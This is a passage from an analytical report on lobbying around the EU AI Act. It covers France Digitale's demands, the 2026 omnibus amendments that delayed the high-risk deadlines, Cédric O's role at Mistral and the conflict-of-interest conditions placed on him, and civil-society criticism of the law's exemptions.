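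Gorzala's optimism and the survey's pessimism are both forecasts, because the high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest and no startup has yet had to go through the whole process. The closest thing to an official finding is in the recitals of the 2026 amending law, where the European Union acknowledges "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". It blames late standards and the slow creation of national authorities, and doesn't suggest that the duties themselves were excessive. This supports France Digitale's claim that there is a problem, but only partly supports its account of the cause.

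### Scarce money or too many rules?

At the 2025 panel *Regulation vs. Attractivity*, Tordeux Bitker attributed Europe's weakness mainly to a lack of money and of the will to create champions. She disagreed with a view popular in Brussels, which the host had mentioned, that foreign companies came to dominate because Europe had not regulated technology for twenty years.

She described regulation as one tool among several, alongside finance, talent and public procurement. She thought competition law could help new search engines and language models enter a market that two or three companies would otherwise control. But it could not replace investment or customers, so she wanted public bodies to buy European technology. She wanted only a pause in new laws, a milder position than that of another panellist, the general counsel of an investment company, who spoke of regulation's "chilling effect"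 and wanted to rework existing laws.

She said that European insurers and pension funds have money but put little of it into venture capital. She cited data showing that European investments were at least as profitable as American ones, and attributed the reluctance to caution and to a mismatch in timing, since life insurance customers can withdraw their savings when they like, while a startup may need many years to repay an investor. She proposed large funds that invest in other funds, to spread the risk and make it easier to get money out.

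If she is right, the AI Act can be only a secondary obstacle. It can't explain why Europe had no technology giants before 2021, when the Commission proposed it. But scarce capital makes compliance harder, because a startup with six months of cash left cannot easily spend two months on documentation. On this reading, her 2024 warning about barriers is compatible with her 2025 diagnosis, but the diagnosis implies that lighter rules alone would not produce the champions she wanted.

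### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The Commission proposed to amend the AI Act on 19 November 2025. The law that resulted, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, completed its adoption on 29 June 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) sets out the old and new dates:

| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
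| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| At least one working sandbox in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

A second proposal in the same package concerned the EU's wider digital rules, including those on data and privacy. It is a separate file, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and these dates do not depend on it.

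France Digitale had published its requests on 26 March 2026, and considered the Commission's proposal generally good for startups. It got a good deal of what it wanted:

| France Digitale's position in March | The law adopted in June |
|---|---|
| Fixed dates for high-risk rules: 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Sets exactly these dates |
| Commission guidelines, ideally six months before the duties begin | Sets no such general interval |
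| European sandboxes, with free and priority access for startups | Allows one run by the AI Office, with priority for smaller firms, but only for certain systems |
| A flexible test for using sensitive data to detect bias | Lets more companies use such data, but only where "strictly necessary" |
| No registration of certain systems, including those exempt under Article 6(3) | Keeps registration for exempt systems, with fewer details to supply |
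| No duty on companies to develop staff's AI literacy | Keeps a softer duty, with no guaranteed level of knowledge |
| Relief for small mid-caps, companies that have just outgrown the small-firm category | Gives them simplified documentation and the lower cap on most fines |

The fixed dates were France Digitale's clearest success. The Commission had wanted to link the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support. France Digitale preferred certainty, and lawmakers agreed, but the duties will now begin even if the standards bodies miss another deadline. The Commission also has until 2 September 2027 to explain how companies should monitor their products after sale, which leaves a startup that sells hiring software three months to prepare instead of the six that France Digitale asked for.

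The European sandbox will probably disappoint many of France Digitale's members. It is only for systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. A startup that builds a hiring tool on somebody else's model will have to use a national sandbox. Its government has until August 2027 to open one, four months before the high-risk duties begin.

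The dispute over bias data also affects hiring tools. To find out whether its software rejects applicants of one ethnic group more often, a company may need to know the applicants' ethnicity, which data protection law treats as especially sensitive. France Digitale argued that a rigid test would prevent startups from correcting such biases. Under the new law, a company may use the data only if synthetic, anonymised or other data would not work. It must keep the data from third parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias. These limits protect applicants from a real danger, but they also require a small company to justify its method before it knows whether its software is biased.

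One change missing from France Digitale's list may help such companies more. The Act already required a high-risk provider and its suppliers, including model developers, to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Under the omnibus, breaching this duty can lead to a fine. A startup with little bargaining power can now remind a large supplier that refusing to cooperate may lead to one.

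The law also lets all small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked enterprises use a simplified quality management system, which was previously reserved for firms with fewer than ten employees. That condition excludes startups that belong to a larger group. Systems already on sale when the high-risk rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Startups tend to redesign their products often, which limits how much this exemption helps them.

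Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reported in July that companies and trade bodies interviewed by Politico found the EU's simplification drive too slow, costly and complicated. They were talking about a dozen bills in fields from energy to agriculture, so their complaints are weak evidence about the AI Act. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argued that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and called the omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real". Her criticism is a little harsh in the case of a company like TechInnovate, which gets simpler forms and new leverage over suppliers, but its hiring tool will still need every safeguard in the original Act.

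## What did critics say about the French startup lobbying?

Most of the published criticism concerned Mistral and the French government. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors corporate lobbying in Brussels, investigated the AI Act negotiations in *Byte by byte* (2023) and in an article published shortly before Parliament's final vote (2024). Both focus on large American companies and two European model developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and neither names France Digitale or Tordeux Bitker. But France Digitale made some of the same demands as those companies, so part of the criticism applies to it too.

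### Cédric O's move from government to Mistral

Cédric O was France's junior minister for digital affairs from March 2019 to May 2022. Two months after leaving, he founded the consulting company Nopeunteo, according to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024). Through Nopeunteo, he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral in April 2023, and he advised Mistral on public affairs until February 2024. Philippe Latombe, president of the parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence, gave these dates when O testified on 13 May 2026, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026).

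The Prairie Institute, an AI research centre in Paris, describes O as a "non-executive co-founder" of Mistral, while Corporate Europe Observatory calls him the company's main lobbyist. Mensch, who testified to the Assemblée nationale a day before O, named only Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix as his co-founders (*Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026).

Critics objected that a former minister was using his contacts for a company in which he held shares. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that those shares had reportedly earned him €23 million and that he had President Macron's ear. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* credits him with a key role in turning the French government against rules for foundation models. He and Mensch also sat on a committee on generative AI that Élisabeth Borne set up as prime minister, so he could advise the government officially too.

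Before he started consulting, O had to consult the HATVP, the French authority that checks former ministers' new jobs for conflicts of interest. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022) allowed the consulting company on several conditions:

| O could not | Until | Effect on his work for Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Work for, advise or invest in a company that he had supervised, contracted with or helped to take decisions about as a minister in the previous three years | No single end date | Little, since Mistral did not exist when he was a minister |
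| Lobby the ministries for the economy, finance, local government and digital affairs | 20 May 2025 | Covered the whole AI Act negotiation |
| Lobby ministers who had served alongside him, or former ministerial advisers still in public posts | Three years after they stopped working together | Covered many of the people he knew best |

Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that the authority had forbidden O to own shares in tech companies, but the authority only suggested that he consult it before investing in a digital company or taking one as a client. O broke the authority's conditions if he persuaded the digital ministry to oppose the model rules. The conditions do not mention the president or the EU institutions, so he probably did not break them if he spoke only to Macron or the European Commission. Corporate Europe Observatory and Social Europe say that he influenced the French position,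 but neither identifies a meeting or message that would show whether he broke the conditions.

The authority confirmed in June 2024 that it had opened a file on him, Electron Libre reported, but the outcome is unclear. That September it approved his plan to run an education company and own 49.5 per cent of it, and repeated most of the earlier limits (HATVP's *Délibération n° 2024-222 du 27 septembre 2024* (2024)). The approval does not concern his work for Mistral.

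In February 2026, when a parliamentary committee questioned the authority's president, Jean Maïa, Latombe raised what was almost certainly O's case, without naming him. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 37* (2026), Maïa answered that the case raised the question of whether the authority could make people respect its conditions, and said it had recently adopted a plan to check on them more closely. The authority forbids fewer than 10 per cent of moves to the private sector and attaches conditions to about 75 per cent, so the system depends on checking that people follow those conditions.

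At his own hearing, O was not asked about the ethics rules, but the inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, suggested that his views had changed once he worked for Mistral. He replied under oath that they had not changed "d'un iota" (one iota) and offered to send her quotations. But at a conference in New York in 2022, when he was still a minister, he said "we need more regulation", even if that meant different rules in Europe and the United States. He was also in office for most of the French presidency of the Council, which added obligations for general-purpose AI to the draft.

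His defence is better than those two facts suggest. A person can want strict rules for risky uses of AI and none for models. In 2026 he still called the Commission's original draft balanced. He also regretted the delay to the high-risk rules, especially for products used by children, although his own company sells AI learning tools to parents and would have to follow those rules. France Digitale had supported the delay.

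He was less reliable on the details. He dated the provisions he disliked to September 2023, but Parliament had adopted its article on foundation models in June. He may have been thinking of the tiers based on a model's power, which became public in October. He also told the inquiry that a developer needs authorisation to train a model above the compute threshold, but the Act only requires the developer to notify the AI Office.

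This criticism is about Mistral, the French government and the ethics authority. Nothing in it implicates France Digitale.

### Did startups give cover to large American companies?

American companies had far more access in Brussels than any startup. In its November 2023 report, Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI so far that year between senior Commission officials and outside groups. Industry and trade associations had 84, civil society had 12 and researchers had one. Google had ten. In Parliament, industry had 185 of the 277 meetings on AI that members registered up to mid-October. In a later article, the organisation put industry's share of the 2023 Commission meetings at 78 per cent, compared with about 87 per cent in the first count, perhaps because the later figure includes the end of the year.

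These companies lacked a sympathetic cause. In March 2023 Microsoft told the Commission that regulation should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", and OpenAI had made the same case shortly before it released ChatGPT. France Digitale and its partner associations published their own version that same month, the busiest of the year for AI lobbying in Parliament. When a French startup makes the argument, it sounds like industrial policy rather than the self-interest of a dominant American company, so a government can adopt it without appearing to help Microsoft.

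In February 2024, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft would invest €15 million, and Mistral would train and distribute its models on Microsoft's servers. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the two had already been negotiating while Mistral lobbied on the AI Act. He reported that many people involved in the law had noticed Microsoft, Google and others lobbying less towards the end, because Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them. Green members of the European Parliament asked the commissioners Thierry Breton and Margrethe Vestager to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft. The Commission also said it would look at the partnership under competition law.

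In June, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company's talks with Mistral had taken "some months of work", and Bertuzzi (2024), in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*, concluded that they had coincided with Mistral's campaign. The overlap is plausible because the political agreement on the Act came less than three months before the partnership became public. Mistral should have disclosed the talks to the officials it was lobbying, because it was asking them to protect a European alternative to American companies.

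But Mistral had its own reasons to oppose rules on models, since models were its business, so the overlap in time does not show that it was a front. Its position also differed from Microsoft's by the autumn of 2023. In a paper of 13 October that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained, Microsoft asked for obligations on "only the most capable category of models", which would have covered the leading American models and probably spared Mistral's. A few weeks later, France, Germany and Italy went further and opposed binding rules on any foundation model. Google's position was closer to theirs, because it wanted negotiators to reject the top tier.

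In a more general reply to the inquiry in 2026, Mensch argued that every new rule sets off a contest to shape how it applies, and that American companies win because they have many more lobbyists in Brussels. Corporate Europe Observatory's meeting counts support him on the number of lobbyists, but they do not explain why his own company, little more than two months old and with about twenty employees, met the head of the Commission's digital department.

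France Digitale has faced a related suspicion over cloud computing. At Maya Noël's April 2026 hearing, recorded by the Assemblée nationale, Latombe complained about medical startups that had insisted during debates on a French digital law that only Amazon's cloud service was adequate. He said he had checked and found that all of them were receiving free credits from Amazon. He then asked Noël whether France Digitale had sent the finance ministry anything to weaken the proposed limits on such credits. Under oath, she answered "Non" and called the credits anticompetitive.

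France Digitale and the watchdog even agree about technical standards. Hidalgo complained that Microsoft and Huawei dominated the drafting. An anonymous participant similarly told Corporate Europe Observatory that big companies have whole teams for standards work, and that some of the consultants in the room need not reveal who pays them. If France Digitale had been acting as cover for Microsoft, it would have had little reason to complain about this in public.

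### The risk to safety and fundamental rights

A third group of critics focused more on what the public would lose than on who was lobbying. An analysis on the legal scholarship site Verfassungsblog (2023), published on 5 December 2023, three days before the political agreement, described the dispute over foundation models as part of a long private-sector campaign against AI regulation. It included trade and business associations among those responsible, which is the closest this criticism comes to France Digitale. Its evidence on lobbying, including a figure of €97 million for the tech sector's annual spending, came largely from Corporate Europe Observatory and Transparency International, so it does not independently confirm the watchdogs' account.

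Critics mainly objected that some dangers, such as bias, originate in the model and not in its use. Parliament wanted developers to show how they had dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of rights groups, already thought this proposal covered foundation models only to a limited extent. In March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory and two partner organisations said the law "largely exempted" general-purpose AI. They exaggerated, but developers below the compute threshold do escape the duties that Chander considered too weak.

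Rights groups' second complaint applies much more directly to France Digitale. It concerned the exemption from the high-risk rules that became Article 6(3), which Hidalgo later called a fine victory. More than a hundred civil society organisations called the exemption a "dangerous loophole" because it let companies decide whether the law applied to them. Parliament's legal service also warned that it gave producers too much discretion.

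The critics' concern was reasonable. Corporate Europe Observatory points to the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Australia, where biased algorithms led to false accusations of benefit fraud against thousands of people. A provider that wrongly classified such a tool as harmless would skip the checks meant to catch its errors. The limits in the final law, including compulsory registration, reduce this danger.

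Microsoft had proposed a weaker requirement in 2023, under which companies would keep the assessment to themselves and show it to authorities on request. France Digitale's request in March 2026 to end registration for exempt systems would have moved the law in the same direction. Lawmakers were right to refuse. An authority can't easily ask for an assessment if it doesn't know the system exists, and registration costs a startup far less than the high-risk duties it avoids.

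### One developer's interest or every startup's?

Mistral stood to gain from an exemption for models, but startups that build on someone else's model could lose information they need. The German AI Association therefore wanted minimum duties for model developers. Its position is good evidence that startups did not all agree, and that an association could oppose heavy regulation of models without opposing all regulation of them.

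Mistral's own statements also make it harder to present the model rules as a threat to its survival. O had written that Parliament's provisions would in effect prohibit European language models. After the agreement, Mensch told *Le Monde* that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us", as Corporate Europe Observatory reported. The requirements had been eased in between, so the two men did not necessarily contradict each other. By 2026 both said that regulation was mainly a problem for newcomers. Mensch told the inquiry that Mistral had five compliance staff, out of about 1,000 employees, and could afford them, but that a new entrepreneur would be frightened off. That may well be true of European regulation as a whole, but it is a weak objection to the compute threshold, which a newcomer without a lot of money is unlikely to reach.

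France Digitale's joint statement with other associations appeared on 13 March 2023, more than six weeks before the date Mensch gives for Mistral's founding. Mistral's lobbying as a company therefore did not lead France Digitale to oppose new rules on models.

France Digitale does sometimes argue from Mistral's needs. In April 2026 Noël opposed a Senate bill that would have required AI companies to prove they had not used copyrighted works. She asked what use it was to put public money into "un Mistral AI" (a Mistral AI) if France then stopped it from developing there. Chatelain replied that a French model was of little value if it copied whole books as American ones did. Noël said authors deserved payment and pointed to France Digitale's proposal for a fund financed by AI producers, but she wanted a European solution, arguing that a French law would drive developers abroad. The bill would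 also have put the burden of proof on companies that use models, so Mistral and many of France Digitale's smaller members shared an interest on this issue.

At the same hearing, Noël divided the association's members into those that create technology and those that use it to provide services, and said that more than 70 per cent consider themselves dependent on American products. France Digitale encourages them to buy European, she said, but can't force them to choose tools that don't meet their needs. Latombe objected that the association wanted public money but had difficulty with repaying it, and wanted regulation enforced "seulement dans un sens" (only in one direction). Noël pointed out that the association had campaigned for the EU's laws on digital markets and online platforms and wanted the Commission to apply them properly.

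Her reply shows that France Digitale does not oppose all regulation. But those laws put their heaviest duties on very large platforms, most of them American, so supporting them places little burden on its members. Latombe's charge of selectivity is fair, and it would also apply to most trade associations.

### How much influence did France Digitale have?

The French government's position in November 2023 matched France Digitale's main demand, but Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha had all made much the same argument. The government also had its own reason to accept that argument, because it wanted a French AI industry. France Digitale's talks with the finance ministry about sandboxes show that it had access to officials, but not that it changed their minds about models.

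The evidence of influence is stronger for the companies. In Germany, the watchdog LobbyControl obtained papers in which Aleph Alpha asked that only applications be regulated, and Corporate Europe Observatory counted twelve meetings between the company and ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023. The German government then took the same position. In France, Mistral and another startup, Dust, dined with Macron at the Élysée Palace. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen "the highest instance of the state" announce something based on it the next. This is the closest thing to an admission of influence on the French side, but Polu did not say in that remark what the announcement was about, and it could have concerned funding rather than the AI Act.

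A comparable case for France Digitale would need a paper or meeting on foundation models from before 9 November 2023, when France openly opposed binding rules, and some sign that officials had used what they heard. The French and EU lobbying registers could help identify a paper or meeting, but a declared meeting shows only access, not whether officials used what they heard. Corporate Europe Observatory had every reason to publicise such a link but published none. Most likely, France Digitale made an existing argument look more representative of startups than it was, while Mistral had the more direct effect on the government's position.
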